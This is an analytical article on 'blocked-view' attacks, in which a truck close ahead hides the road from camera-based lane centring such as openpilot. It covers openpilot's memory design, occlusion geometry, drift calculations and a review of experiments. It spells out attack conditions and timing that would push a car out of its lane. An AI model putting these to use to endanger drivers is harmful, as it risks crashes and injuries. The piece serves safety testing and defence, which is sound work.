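# Blocked-view attacks on camera-based driver assistance with short memory

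## What the attack is and which systems it concerns

A blocked-view attack uses one vehicle to hide the road from the camera that another vehicle relies on to steer. It threatens driver-assistance software that steers from the current image and a short run of past ones. For example, a car is on a motorway with lane centring on, so software steers continuously to keep it near the middle of its lane. A truck moves in close ahead, and its rear doors fill the middle of the picture and hide the lane lines further up the road. Then the road begins to bend. The camera still works and its image is sharp, but the image no longer shows the shape of the road. After a second or two, the past images that the software keeps don't show it either.

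Engineers call it occlusion when an object blocks part of a camera's view. The blocked interval is the time during which the road features needed for steering are out of view. Few blockages are total. Some lane marking often remains visible beside a truck ahead, and the truck's movement is also a clue to the road's direction, since the truck usually has to follow the same bend. Software that learned from human driving may well have learned to follow the vehicle in front. So a truck ahead, even a close one, does not by itself send a car out of its lane. The outcome depends on how much usable information about the lane remains available, and for how long.

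### Level 2 and openpilot

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road at all times and correct the software without being prompted. At Level 3, the software also monitors the road within set conditions, and the driver must take over when it requests this. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) surveyed mass-produced systems in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* and found that most were still Level 2 according to their makers' own documents. The driver of a Level 2 car is therefore the official safeguard against every steering error, including one caused by a truck blocking the camera's view, and may remember a sign that warned of the bend.

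openpilot is a Level 2 system that outsiders can study closely, because its code is open. The American company comma.ai, which George Hotz founded, publishes the software and sells a $999 device to run it. The device sits on the windscreen and plugs into the car's own data network. In late October 2026 comma.ai's home page, *make driving chill*, gave a figure of more than 30,000 cars with such a device, listed over 350 compatible models, and advertised a "hands-off, eyes-on driving experience". The company's notes to the 2022 release, *openpilot 0.9.0*, tell drivers to stay attentive and ready to take over at all times.

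In some car models, openpilot controls both steering and speed, as the Chinese trade outlet 汽车商业评论 explained in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). In others, it only centres the car in its lane, and the factory's adaptive cruise control handles following distance and braking. If a truck cuts in ahead of a car with this split arrangement, the cruise control may keep its distance normally while the steering software has lost track of the road, so normal behaviour from one system is no evidence that the other is working.

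openpilot is also under official scrutiny, for a different reason. On September 21, 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary investigation of comma's devices that covers five crashes, with three people dead and eleven injured. Some of the cars reportedly struck stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. That points to trouble with detecting a vehicle ahead or braking for it. It is no evidence of a blocked-view attack, and the agency has yet to verify whether openpilot was in control in each case.

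### From camera frame to steering command

Openpilot's software goes through four steps between the camera and the steering wheel. It starts with frames from two forward-facing cameras, one with a wide field of view and one with a narrow field. Because owners mount the device in slightly different places, the software warps each image to match what a camera in a standard position would have recorded. In the older, single-camera version that Chen and colleagues analyzed, this step also cropped away most of the outer image, leaving a narrow picture that a close vehicle quickly fills. The wide camera in later versions makes it more likely that some lane marking beside the vehicle stays in view.

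A neural network then turns each frame into features, a list of numbers that condenses what the picture contains. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), comma.ai's own account of the design, describes how the company trains this network to predict lane lines, road edges, the vehicle ahead and the car's own future path. The predicted lane lines appear on the driver's screen, but the steering policy never uses them. It works from the features, which can reflect anything in the image that helped to predict human driving, such as a kerb, a barrier or the line of traffic. Hidden lane markings are therefore a problem for openpilot mainly because a truck that hides them also hides most of the other cues to the road's shape.

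The software then decides where to go. In the 2022 version, the network produced five candidate paths, each made up of 33 points in three dimensions, and the software chose the one with the highest confidence. In the newer design, a small transformer, a type of network that weighs the items of a sequence against one another, takes in the recent features and outputs a desired acceleration and a desired curvature. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so it is zero on a straight road and 0.002 per metre on a bend with a radius of 500 metres.

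Last, a controller converts the curvature into a command for the steering motor and sends it over the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic units. Some cars accept a steering angle and others a torque (twisting force). To find the torque, the controller first calculates lateral acceleration, which equals curvature times speed squared. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the 500-metre bend needs 1.8 metres per second squared. According to the 0.9.0 notes, lateral acceleration is nearly proportional to the torque on the tyre after a correction for the road's banking, and openpilot learns the exact factor for each car as it drives.

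This last step is path tracking, which means steering the car along a path the software has planned. MathWorks' *Lateral Driver*, the manual page for a simulation component, describes the job as closing the loop between a predefined path and the vehicle's actual motion. Lane centring also includes finding out where the lane goes. If the planned path runs straight on where the road bends, a flawless path tracker steers the car out of its lane with zero tracking error. A better steering controller therefore cannot compensate for a hidden road, and a test that only measures how closely a car follows its planned path will miss this failure.

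### How much of the past a model keeps

A single-frame model computes its steering from the current image alone. The earliest openpilot was of this kind. Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls a network that predicted the steering angle from one picture. It drove for perhaps ten seconds before small errors built up and the car drifted to one side. Comma's first remedy was a second network that estimated the positions of the left and right lane lines, and the first openpilot combined the two roughly as follows:

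steering angle = f_angle(imageₜ) − α · mean(f_lane(imageₜ))

The mean of the two lane-line positions is zero when the car is midway between them, and α sets how strongly the software corrects any offset. Both terms depend only on the image at time t. When a truck hides the lines, the software has no basis in the next frame for the correction that kept the car in the middle.

A recurrent state is a running summary of the past that a model updates at every frame. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a common form of it, and its update is a blend:

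sₜ = (1 − zₜ) · sₜ₋₁ + zₜ · cₜ

Here sₜ is the summary after frame t, and cₜ is a candidate that the network computes from the new frame and the old summary. At each frame, the network also sets a gate zₜ between 0 and 1 for every entry in the summary. If z stayed at 0.1, about 12 per cent of an old entry would remain after 20 frames, compared with about 82 per cent if z stayed at 0.01. A recurrent state therefore has no fixed cut-off. In principle, a model with the right training could retain the shape of the road through a long blockage by keeping the relevant gates close to 0. But each blocked frame can also add misleading information to the summary, which is called state contamination. This contamination can persist after the blockage ends.

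A fixed temporal window holds the last n frames, or features computed from them, and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Every frame is gone after n steps, including misleading frames and the last good view of the road. No recurrent state can guarantee that a misleading frame's influence ends after n steps.

The length of a window is only an upper limit on useful memory, because whether a model uses its older frames depends on its training. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports a steering error of 0.049 for a driving policy that worked from one frame. A policy with temporal features, trained only to reproduce the right controls, did only slightly better, at 0.043. The error fell to 0.033, a third below the single-frame figure, when the training also required the model to predict how the scene would develop. These results cover driving in general and don't directly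 measure what happens when a truck blocks the view, but they suggest that a model which nearly always has the road in its latest frame may learn little from earlier frames, however long its window.

### openpilot's change of memory

The version of openpilot that Chen and colleagues examined in the first half of 2022 processed two consecutive frames at each step and fed the result to a GRU. Later that year, version 0.9.0 replaced the GRU with a fixed-length history. In the release notes, comma gives two reasons for the change. GRUs tend to learn a compressed summary of the past, which made the model lag and react slowly to sudden changes. The fixed-length history also made the model less prone to what comma calls cheating.

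Cheating is a side effect of training in a simulator. To teach a model to recover from mistakes, comma has to show it the road from positions that the recorded car never occupied. At the time, the simulator created those views by shifting recorded images according to estimated depth. This leaves visible flaws that grow with the distance from the original position. A network can use the flaws to tell how far off course it is without learning anything about the road, but a policy that depends on them won't have them in a real car. The notes contain no measurements of either benefit. Both reasons make sense for ordinary traffic, though reacting quickly to the newest frame is of doubtful value when that frame shows only the back of a truck.

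The same release capped the information that can pass from each frame to the later layers at about 700 bits (under 90 bytes), again to guard against cheating. Only a very condensed description of the road fits within that limit. So even while a clear frame remained in that version's history, the model had only a short summary of the image to fall back on.

In *openpilot 0.10.3*, comma later replaced the fixed-length layer with a variable-length one, in which the output at each moment can depend only on that moment and earlier ones. The change did not alter how the software behaved, but it allowed training with windows of other lengths. The current design, described in the notes to *openpilot 0.11* (2026), is a small transformer with 2 seconds of context at 5 frames per second, or about ten frames. One second into a complete blockage, about five of those frames still show the road, and after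 two seconds none do.

Comma announced another release, 0.11.2, on October 23, 2026. The ten-frame figure is for 0.11 and an update can change it, so anyone assessing a particular car should check the window for the version it runs.

In addition to images, the openpilot model from version 0.9.7 onwards "inputs the past curvature for smoother and more accurate lateral control", according to the release notes reproduced by NewReleases in *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.7*. This second source of information about the past can help when the camera's view is blocked. If the car was already in the bend when the truck cut in, its recent curvature indicates how sharp the bend is, and holding that value is a fair guess for a while. But if the bend begins after the truck cuts in, the recent curvature is zero, and holding it sends the car straight on.

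With an input of this kind, a trace of the old view can also outlast the window, because a command computed while the road was in view feeds into the next command, which feeds into the one after it. It is less clear whether the newest models still have this input. Goff and colleagues define a policy in general as a function of past observations and past actions, but they describe the inputs of their temporal model simply as the image features of the last 2 seconds. A tester would have to check the code of the release in question.

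The remaining inputs help less. Version 0.10.3 also encodes a signal for intended manoeuvres such as lane changes, and a marker for left-hand or right-hand traffic, but neither describes the road ahead. The torque factors that openpilot learns for each car persist from one trip to the next, but they concern tyres and steering. The current device, the comma four, has an accelerometer, a gyroscope and high-precision GPS besides its three cameras, as Dnistran reported in *The Fisker Ocean May Finally Get Hands-Free Driving*. Goff and colleagues nevertheless restrict their driving policy to camera images, so the steering decision does not use the measurements that the device could supply for dead reckoning, which estimates position from measured speed and turning.

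Training may also leave the policy poorly prepared for a blocked view. The 0.11 notes list the disturbances that comma adds in simulation to make the policy more robust, such as delays, steering errors and changes in pitch, but the list does not include a hidden road. However, the simulator itself learned from 2.5 million minutes of real driving, which must include a great deal of driving behind trucks. Experiments are needed to determine how well that exposure prepares the policy for a long blockage at the start of a bend.

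### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a vehicle large enough to hide the lane, positioned close ahead of the target. The blockage must outlast the target's memory and coincide with a change in the road's direction. The attacker does not need to break into the software, send a radio signal or use a specially designed image. Nor does the attacker need to know the exact details of the target's memory, though anyone can look them up for openpilot.

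Although the attack requires little, the attacker cannot steer the target, because the direction and size of any error depend on the road and the model. The target's driver can also end the attack at any moment by taking the wheel. A longer following distance weakens the attack because the vehicle in front blocks less of the view. A truck 2.5 metres wide covers about 14 degrees of the view from 10 metres away and less than 5 degrees from 30 metres, so a cruise control that drops back after a vehicle cuts in also lets the camera see more of the road.

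Openpilot may not keep such a gap reliably. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that openpilot kept a larger distance in steady cruising than an earlier version had, but braked harshly when it approached a vehicle ahead. Once the gap had shrunk to about 2 metres, openpilot could no longer detect that vehicle through the camera, and the car accelerated into it. In the same tests, without any attack, openpilot also centred the car poorly in fast turns, so it already had little margin there for a further loss of information.

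Several better-known attacks on driving cameras look similar and differ in what the attacker has to supply:

- A printed patch puts a computed pattern into the scene. The one in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) lay on the road surface and targeted openpilot's lane detection, while *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) put its pattern on a vehicle, so that the vehicle's apparent position shifted as the viewing angle changed.
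- Dazzling light spoils the image or the detection of objects in it, as the flashing lamps of emergency vehicles did in *PaniCar* (2025); a survey of sensor attacks, *SoK* (2025), traces strong light through errors in estimated depth to unwanted braking or drifting.
- A covered lens, whether under tape or mud, removes the whole scene at once and for as long as the cover stays on, and it leaves an image that is plainly abnormal.

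In a blocked-view attack, the camera captures an accurate, ordinary image, so software that looks for strange patterns, glare or a dead camera finds nothing.

The attack threatens systems that steer using forward cameras, have a memory shorter than the time the view could plausibly be blocked, and have no other onboard source for the shape of the road. openpilot's steering policy, as comma describes it, meets all three conditions. A system's reliance on cameras alone is not enough to show that it is at risk. Tesla's system also relies entirely on cameras, according to 汽车商业评论, but its memory was designed separately, so its vulnerability would have to be tested directly rather than inferred from an openpilot result.

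Innocent traffic blocks the view in the same way, and far more often. A truck driver who changes lanes before a bend produces the same images as an attacker, so a defence can't depend on the driver's intent. *DRIFT* (2026) shows how to find such moments in recordings of ordinary traffic. Its procedure checks the position of every heavy vehicle relative to a chosen car, marks the frames in which one lies inside a rectangle directly ahead, and uses those frames to set the time windows for study. Engineers could use the same method to estimate how long ordinary blockages last on a given road. The estimate would be rough, because the procedure uses only recorded positions, and a truck inside the rectangle may still leave enough of the lane in view to steer by.

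## How a blocked view becomes a steering error

### How much of the lane a truck hides

The truck's effect on lane centring depends on how much of the lane lines it hides, which we can calculate from a few lengths.

Assume a straight, flat road with a car and a truck both in the middle of the lane, and a camera in the middle of the car. Treat the truck as a box that reaches down to the road. Trucks on the main US road network may be 102 inches (2.6 m) wide, according to FHWA's *Federal Size Regulations for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, a summary by the US Federal Highway Administration. The truck's rear corners are then 1.3 m to either side of the camera's axis. A freeway lane is 12 feet (3.6 m) wide in the same agency's design table, FHWA's *Lane Width*, which puts the lines 1.8 m to either side. A line of sight that just clears a rear corner at distance d is 1.3 m off the axis at that point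 and keeps spreading, so it meets the lane line at

x = d · 1.8 / 1.3 ≈ 1.38d

The camera sees the lane line up to that distance, and the truck hides everything beyond it.

| Gap to the truck | Visible line, measured from the camera | Travel time at 30 m/s | Sideways shift of the line at that distance in a bend of 1,000 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 14 m | 0.46 s | 0.10 m |
| 20 m | 28 m | 0.92 s | 0.38 m |
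| 40 m | 55 m | 1.85 s | 1.53 m |

The Texas Department of Transportation's *8.1.2 Target Design Values* lists 12-foot lanes with design speeds of 60 to 75 mph, so 30 m/s (67 mph) is an ordinary speed on such roads.

The last column shows why a close truck does so much harm. In a bend of radius R, the line moves sideways by about x²/2R over a distance x, so four times the gap gives sixteen times the shift. With a gap of 10 m, the line has moved about 10 cm by the point where it disappears, roughly the width of the paint. The software can read even this shift as a bend only if it has the car's heading exactly right, because a car that points slightly to one side on a straight road produces nearly the same picture. Only the bow in the line distinguishes the two, and this is x²/8R, or 2.4 cm for the 10 m gap and 38 cm for the 40 m gap. As the gap shrinks, the software therefore loses the bend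 well before it loses the car's position in the lane, which the nearest stretch of line still shows.

The car also takes part of that 0.46 s to respond. The release notes for comma's *openpilot 0.9.9* define lateral delay as the time the car takes to reach the lateral acceleration that the software has commanded. This delay includes processing time, steering actuator delay and steering lag, and it differs even between cars of the same model. From *openpilot 0.10* onwards, the software estimates the delay while the car is driving. If the delay is 0.3 s, the car covers 9 of its 14 visible metres before a new command takes full effect.

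The camera also cannot use all 14 m. An image 30 degrees wide shows a line 1.8 m to the side only from 6.7 m onwards, which leaves about 7 m of line in view. An image 60 degrees wide shows it from 3.1 m, if the bonnet does not get in the way. For broken lines, marking guidance from TxDOT recommends 10-foot dashes with 30-foot gaps, or a similar ratio, so each unpainted stretch is 9.1 m long. The narrower image would therefore contain no paint on that side about a sixth of the time. In a middle lane, where both lines are broken and the dashes usually run side by side, both can disappear from the image at once.

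For other positions, the same rule applies to each side separately. A line stays visible to a distance equal to the gap, d, multiplied by the sideways distance from the camera to the line and divided by the sideways distance from the camera to the truck's corner on that side. If the truck is 0.3 m left of centre, the right-hand line stays visible to 1.8d and the left-hand line only to about 1.13d. A passenger car 1.8 m wide leaves both lines visible to 2d.

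A truck that straddles the left-hand line hides less of what the software needs. Its right-hand corner is then 0.5 m left of the camera's axis, so the whole right-hand line stays in view if nothing else blocks it. If the lane width is known, the software can work out both the car's position and the shape of the road from that one line. The software therefore keeps one good line for much of a cut-in, and most of the disruption comes after the truck has settled into the lane.

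Bends also affect how much of the lane line the camera can see, but only at longer gaps. When car and truck are both in a bend of 1,000 m radius, a truck 40 m ahead is 0.8 m off the camera's axis. At any gap above about 28 m, the whole line on the inside of the bend comes into view. At 10 m, the truck is only 5 cm off the axis, and the visible stretch grows by a few tens of centimetres. Dropping back from 10 m to 30 m therefore more than triples the visible stretch.

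Real traffic is less orderly than these examples. *DRIFT* computes the area hidden from a chosen car by heavy vehicles in each frame of recorded traffic, marking the hidden cells on an overhead grid. Engineers could lay a lane map over this grid to find how much of the lane line each truck hid. This would still not account for worn paint, glare and rain, which shorten the usable view further.

### What the window still holds

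If a blockage hides every usable cue to the road for B seconds, a window of n frames at f frames per second holds n − f·B clear frames when the blockage ends. Openpilot's ten-frame window has five clear frames left after 1 s and none after 2 s. Cinque, another version, which *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on, uses eight pairs of frames 0.2 s apart, so 1.6 s of blockage fills its window with blocked frames.

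Blocked frames stay in the 2 s window after the truck has moved away. If the view returns after 1 s, half the window remains blocked for the next second, because the new clear frames replace clear ones from before the blockage. The blocked frames then start to drop out, and the last one goes 2 s after the view returned. After a 2 s blockage, the blocked share falls steadily from all to none over the following 2 s. In general, when the view is blocked for B seconds, a window of W seconds contains at least one blocked frame for B + W seconds, or 3 s and 4 s in these two cases.

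How long this delays the car's correction depends on the model. A model that relies mainly on its newest frame can react almost at once, because one clear frame shows where the lines are. If the model relies on agreement between frames, it may need most of the 2 s. The window itself can therefore delay the correction by at most the time it takes to refill completely.

The two-second window covers 60 m of road at 30 m/s but only 10 m at 5 m/s. When the car is stationary, the window fills with ten nearly identical frames. If the car waits behind a truck for more than 2 s, the system loses every earlier view of the road, although the road has not changed and the last clear frame would be just as useful as before.

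An old frame is useful only while it shows road that the car has yet to reach. If the camera had a preview of P metres just before the truck cut in, a car travelling at v m/s reaches the end of that stretch after P/v seconds. At 30 m/s, a 60 m preview lasts 2 s, the same as the memory window, so lengthening the window alone would gain almost nothing. At 5 m/s, the same preview lasts 12 s, but the system still discards the frame after 2 s. With a 120 m preview at 30 m/s, the last clear frame is discarded with 60 m of known road still ahead. If the bend lies beyond the preview distance, no frame showed it, so memory of any length can't help.

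### Three faults that look alike from the driver's seat

A car that runs wide behind a truck may do so because the useful frames have expired, because blocked frames have contaminated the memory, or because the model gives the past the wrong weight. These faults need different repairs. A simplified model makes the difference clear. Suppose that each frame i in the window implies a curvature κᵢ for the piece of road the car is on now, and that the software takes a weighted average:

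κ̂ = w₁κ₁ + w₂κ₂ + … + w₁₀κ₁₀, with weights that add up to 1

A real network is far more complicated than an average, but it can have the same faults. Suppose the true curvature is 0.001 per metre (a radius of 1,000 m) and each blocked frame implies a straight road, so its curvature κ is 0.

**Expired frames.** After 2 s of complete blockage, no clear frames remain in memory, so all ten values are 0 and their average is 0 whatever weights the software uses. This fault is recognizable by its timing, because the steering stays about right while clear frames remain and goes wrong roughly when the last one drops out. Shortening the window makes that last frame drop out earlier by the same amount.

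Driving models show the same weakness with hidden road users. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most end-to-end systems rely on current observations to register that a vehicle or pedestrian exists, so a long occlusion can delete it from the plan. When the model in their tests kept a persistent record of road users, its mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) in detecting those the sensors could not observe rose from 0 to 0.249. Average planning error fell from 0.61 to 0.54. The tests did not cover hidden lanes, but a bend that leaves the window is lost in much the same way.

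**Contaminated memory.** With equal weights and a blockage of 1 s, half the frames still give 0.001 and the other half give 0, so κ̂ is 0.0005. The false observations dilute the correct ones still in memory. The error can be worse if the network reads the edge of a trailer or a seam in the asphalt as a lane line and steers towards a bend that does not exist. Contaminated memory can be recognised by an error that starts while clear frames remain, changes with the truck's appearance or sideways position, and outlasts the blockage.

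In a recurrent state, the error has no fixed end. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA-Lane*, whose tests with corrupted memory support this account, describe it with a recursion that in its simplest form reads

εₜ = a·εₜ₋₁ + b·ηₜ

Here εₜ is the error in the state after frame t, ηₜ is the false part of the new observation, a is the share of the state that survives each step, and b is how strongly the model writes new observations into the state. If a = 0.9 and every blocked frame adds 0.1 to the error, the error reaches 0.65 after ten blocked frames and is still 0.23 ten clear frames later. A larger a would preserve both the last good view of the road and the false observations for longer.

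**Wrong weight.** Suppose the newest frame gets a weight of 0.7 and the other nine share the remaining 0.3. After a single blocked frame, κ̂ falls to 0.0003, even though the other nine frames are clear. With equal weights, it would fall only to 0.0009. This fault produces a large error from the first blocked frames onwards, and the error hardly depends on what the older frames contain. If a recording with a left-hand bend in the old frames produces the same steering as one with a right-hand bend, the model is not using its memory. Conversely, a model that gives the past too much weight steers well during the blockage but reacts late to the first clear frames, the kind of lag that led comma to abandon its GRU.

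Classical control engineering has the same problem in a more transparent form. The lane-keeping system in Lee (2026), in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, predicts the car's position and heading and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + L · (measurement − predicted measurement)

The gain L determines how strongly each camera measurement counts. Lee's filter estimates the effect of the road's curvature along with the car's motion, and treats that effect as constant between corrections. If such a filter set L to 0 during a blockage, it would keep its last curvature estimate. If it kept L unchanged and accepted a false measurement, the error would carry into its estimate. Lee models camera errors as random noise that averages out to zero. A truck blocking the view can produce errors that all point in the same direction,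 which averaging over more frames does not remove.

The faults can occur together, and one may hide another. A model that hardly uses its older frames will show no change when they expire, so finding no jump at 2 s does not show that the memory works.

### From a wrong curvature to metres off course

Once the command is wrong, the size of the lateral deviation is a matter of simple mechanics. Lee describes the car by its sideways offset from the lane centre and its heading, with the road's curvature as an outside disturbance. The heading error ψ is the angle between the car's direction and the direction of the lane, as *Evaluation of A Semi-Autonomous Lane Departure Correction System Using Naturalistic Driving Data* (2017) defines it. Lee's full model includes tyre stiffness, mass and the distances to the axles. For a rough estimate, assume instead that speed v is constant, angles are small,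 the car follows every command at once, and neither driver nor software corrects the error. The offset y then changes at the rate

dy/dt = vψ

If the heading error stays constant for T seconds, the car drifts by

y = vψT

A heading error of 0.5 degrees is 0.0087 radians, so at 30 m/s the car drifts about 0.5 m in 2 s.

A curvature error Δκ, the difference between the road's curvature and the car's, makes the heading error itself grow, at the rate vΔκ. After T seconds it has reached vΔκT. Adding up the drift along the way gives

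y = ½Δκv²T²

Since Δκv² is the lateral acceleration the car lacks, this is the formula for distance under constant acceleration. If the car has both an initial heading error and a curvature error, the two drifts add.

A car that steers straight on where a bend of 1,000 m radius begins has a curvature error of 0.001 per metre. At 30 m/s the missing lateral acceleration is 0.9 m/s², so the car is y = 0.45T² metres off course after T seconds. If it is 1.8 m wide and starts in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, it has 0.9 m of room on each side, and its side reaches the line after √2 s, or about 1.4 s. After 2 s it is 1.8 m off course, with its centre on the line. The driver may not be able to keep the car in its lane, because 1.4 s is well below the average reaction time of 2.5 s quoted in UC Irvine's summary of research on openpilot.

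In this bend, the car leaves its lane after travelling √(2 · 0.9 · R) metres, or 42 m, whatever its speed. At 15 m/s, that takes 2.8 s. Slowing down gives the driver and the software more time, and the car also takes longer to cover a given preview distance.

At 30 m/s, the margin lasts 1.0 s in a bend of 500 m radius and 2.0 s in one of 2,000 m. Road design limits how short this time can be. According to TxDOT's *4.7 Horizontal Alignment*, designers base the radius on design speed, the banking of the road and the sideways friction of the tyres. If banking and friction together allow a lateral acceleration of 0.15 g, a value chosen here for illustration, a car travelling at the design speed would use up the 0.9 m margin in about 1.1 s in the sharpest permitted bend, and a faster car would use it up sooner.

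The direction of the drift depends on what the truck hid. If a bend begins unseen and the car goes straight, it leaves the lane on the outside of the bend. If the car is already turning and holds its last curvature after the bend ends, it leaves on the inside. In an S-bend, where a left-hand curve of 1,000 m radius turns directly into a right-hand one, holding the old value doubles the curvature error to 0.002 and cuts the time to 1.0 s.

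These examples assume that the curvature changes abruptly. Road builders often make bends tighten gradually, which gives the car more time. If the curvature rises evenly from 0 to 0.001 over the first 60 m, a car that drives straight on at 30 m/s uses up its margin in about 2.3 s instead of 1.4 s.

A brief error does little damage. The survey *SoK* notes that an attack on lane detection has to keep working from frame to frame to cause a planning error and then drive the car off the road. By the formula, the car in the example moves less than 2 cm off course if it steers straight for 0.2 s, the interval between two of openpilot's stored frames. Its heading is then 0.34 degrees wrong, which adds 18 cm of drift per second until the next good frame allows a correction.

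Measurements on human drivers suggest how far the simple formula can be trusted. *A Learning-Based Approach for Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2017) predicted the sideways position of cars with ten drivers, holding road curvature and speed constant within each prediction. The error was about three times as large for predictions 3 s ahead as for 0.5 s ahead, rising from 0.06 to 0.21 for the driver with the smallest errors and from 0.17 to 0.51 for the one with the largest. A pure heading error would have grown sixfold and a pure curvature error 36-fold. But these drivers could see the road and kept correcting, and the prediction model had been fitted to their driving, whereas the quadratic formula applies to a car that nobody corrects.

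### Why the deviation keeps growing after the view returns

When the truck moves away, the car is still pointing in the wrong direction. After driving straight for 1 s at 30 m/s in the bend of 1,000 m radius, it is only 0.45 m off course, but its heading is off by 1.7 degrees and it is drifting outwards at 0.9 m/s. The software has to stop that drift before it can bring the car back on course.

Let T now include the lateral delay as well as the time spent steering wrongly. Let a be the missing lateral acceleration, and let c be the extra lateral acceleration, beyond what the bend itself requires, with which the car then corrects. The car goes on drifting for a further (aT)²/2c metres before it starts to return, so the largest deviation is

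y_max = ½aT² · (1 + a/c)

With a delay of 0.3 s, T is 1.3 s. If the car corrects with c = 1 m/s², its total lateral acceleration is 1.9 m/s² and its largest deviation is about 1.4 m. The car ends up half a metre over the line, although it used only half its margin during the blockage. To stay within the lane under these assumptions, the car can steer wrongly for no more than about 0.7 s. The 1.4 s in the simpler calculation is the time until the car crosses the line. To prevent the crossing, the view has to return well before then.

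A stronger correction returns the car to its path sooner but makes it swerve. Gao and colleagues trained their version of openpilot on recovery paths that corrected the offset and heading error within 2, 2.5 or 3 s, using the shortest of these times that kept lateral acceleration within 4 m/s². Even a successful recovery can therefore take longer than the blockage that made it necessary. Their training included no recovery path for a car more than 5 m or 60 degrees off its reference.

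A car is travelling at 30 m/s when a truck cuts in and hides the road completely for 3 s. The car reaches a bend 1 s after the cut-in. Before the truck arrived, the camera could see 60 m ahead, so the last clear frames show the first 30 m of the bend. A model that uses its memory well can therefore steer correctly for the first second in the bend. Two seconds after the cut-in, the last clear frame expires and the car reaches the end of the road it has seen. If the model then defaults to steering straight, it does so for 1 s, and the car ends up about half a metre over the line, as calculated above. If the model holds the curvature of the bend, the car stays in its lane. Two models with the same memory window can thus behave quite differently in the same blockage, depending on their default once the last clear frame expires.

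### When the error stays harmless

On a straight road, a model that falls back on steering straight happens to be correct, so only the heading error makes the car drift. At 30 m/s, the car uses up its 0.9 m sideways margin in 3.4 s if the error is 0.5 degrees, and in 17 s if it is 0.1 degrees. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the model's memory from a successful drive behind a truck on a straight road.

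Visible road edges, such as nearby lane lines, a kerb, a barrier or the edge of the asphalt, also limit the steering error. If the camera can see even a short stretch of one, the software can measure how far the car has drifted and steer against the drift without knowing the bend ahead. If it adds 0.0025 per metre of curvature for every metre of offset, the car settles 0.4 m from the middle in the 1,000 m bend, where the correction supplies the full 0.001 per metre that the bend requires. The offset then stays constant instead of growing with T². Lee's controller also estimates the effect of the unknown curvature from such offsets, which brings the remaining error in steady cornering close to zero, but it needs a continuing supply of measurements. In a partial blockage, a visible line near the car therefore usually limits an error that would keep growing in a complete blockage, provided that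 the model uses the line and the car can respond in time.

The truck can also serve as a guide if it keeps to its lane, because the car could follow its path round the corner without knowing the shape of the bend. At close range, the truck's sideways position is a poor measure of the bend. A car steering along an arc towards a point d metres ahead and y metres to the side needs a curvature of 2y/d². If the truck wanders 0.2 m within its lane at a gap of 10 m, the implied curvature changes by 0.004, which is the curvature of a bend of 250 m radius. At 40 m, the same movement changes it by only 0.00025. It is uncertain whether openpilot steers by following the truck. Gao and colleagues describe its explicit estimate of the lead vehicle as an input to speed control, and any influence of the truck on steering would have to come through the image features.

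The same cue becomes misleading when the truck leaves the lane. A car that follows the truck round a bend may also follow it over the line during a lane change or into an exit. If the truck is still hiding the lane lines, the camera image contains little that would reveal the error.

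## What experiments have shown

No published experiment appears to have used one vehicle to block the cameras of a driver-assistance system while varying the length of that system's memory. The case for the blocked-view attack therefore rests on indirect evidence, and nobody has shown that a production car fails this way.

VehicleSec, a yearly vehicle security symposium organised by the computing association USENIX, would be a natural place to present a test in which a vehicle simply blocks the camera's view. *VehicleSec '25 Technical Sessions* (USENIX, 2025) and *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (USENIX, 2026) list no such test, though one may exist elsewhere. They do list attacks that use glowing road markers against lane detection, mirrors against laser sensors, and a light-bending film against cameras.

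The closest entry in the 2026 programme is a benchmark by Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues, who train an attacking car in a driving simulator. The attacker can do only what any car can do, and can't touch the victim's sensors or software. On simulated highways, it raised the victim's rate of failed missions by 10 percentage points. But the attacker could also cut the victim off or force it to brake, so we can't tell how many of these failures, if any, came from blocking the victim's view of the road.

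Real incidents don't supply the missing evidence. In a keynote at the same symposium, André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor said that confirmed attacks on vehicles remain largely limited to theft and engine tuning.

The limited evidence on openpilot in similar traffic is mixed. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* found that, without an attack, openpilot avoided accidents in most scenarios, including those with vehicles cutting in, but collided when the vehicle ahead braked abruptly on a curve. That collision was a failure to stop, though, and the tests did not measure how much of the lane was hidden or for how long.

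A direct test would change only the model's memory and keep its training, the truck and the bend the same. It would also be closed-loop, meaning that the system's steering changes what its cameras see next. None of the experiments below does all of this. Some let a model drive after it has lost a cue it needs, while others disturb its images or show it false information.

### Lane-keeping failures in production cars

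Researchers have recorded many examples of production cars straying from their lanes. In *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) published 389.1 hours of driving data from 62 car models. Most of it comes from three drivers who drove rented cars around Tampa, Florida, using the factory lane-keeping assist wherever they could. In a companion paper, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) identified the moments when a car was more than 0.25 m from the middle of its lane or the system switched itself off.

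On nearly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the middle of the lane. The main factors behind the failures were faded markings, markings that hardly stood out from the pavement, and sharp curves. Vehicles hiding the lines were not listed among the main factors.

This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the method would probably have missed them. An image-reading language model labelled the scenes for worn markings, weather, lighting, traffic density and several other properties, but it had no label for lines hidden by another vehicle. It also processed each frame together with its neighbouring frames, partly to see past windscreen wipers and water drops, which can remove a short blockage from the labels.

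A more serious weakness is that the researchers measured lane position with openpilot's lane detection, which ran on a comma device behind the windscreen without controlling the car. A truck that hides the lane lines from the car's own camera also hides them from this device, so the data would be least reliable when the view is blocked.

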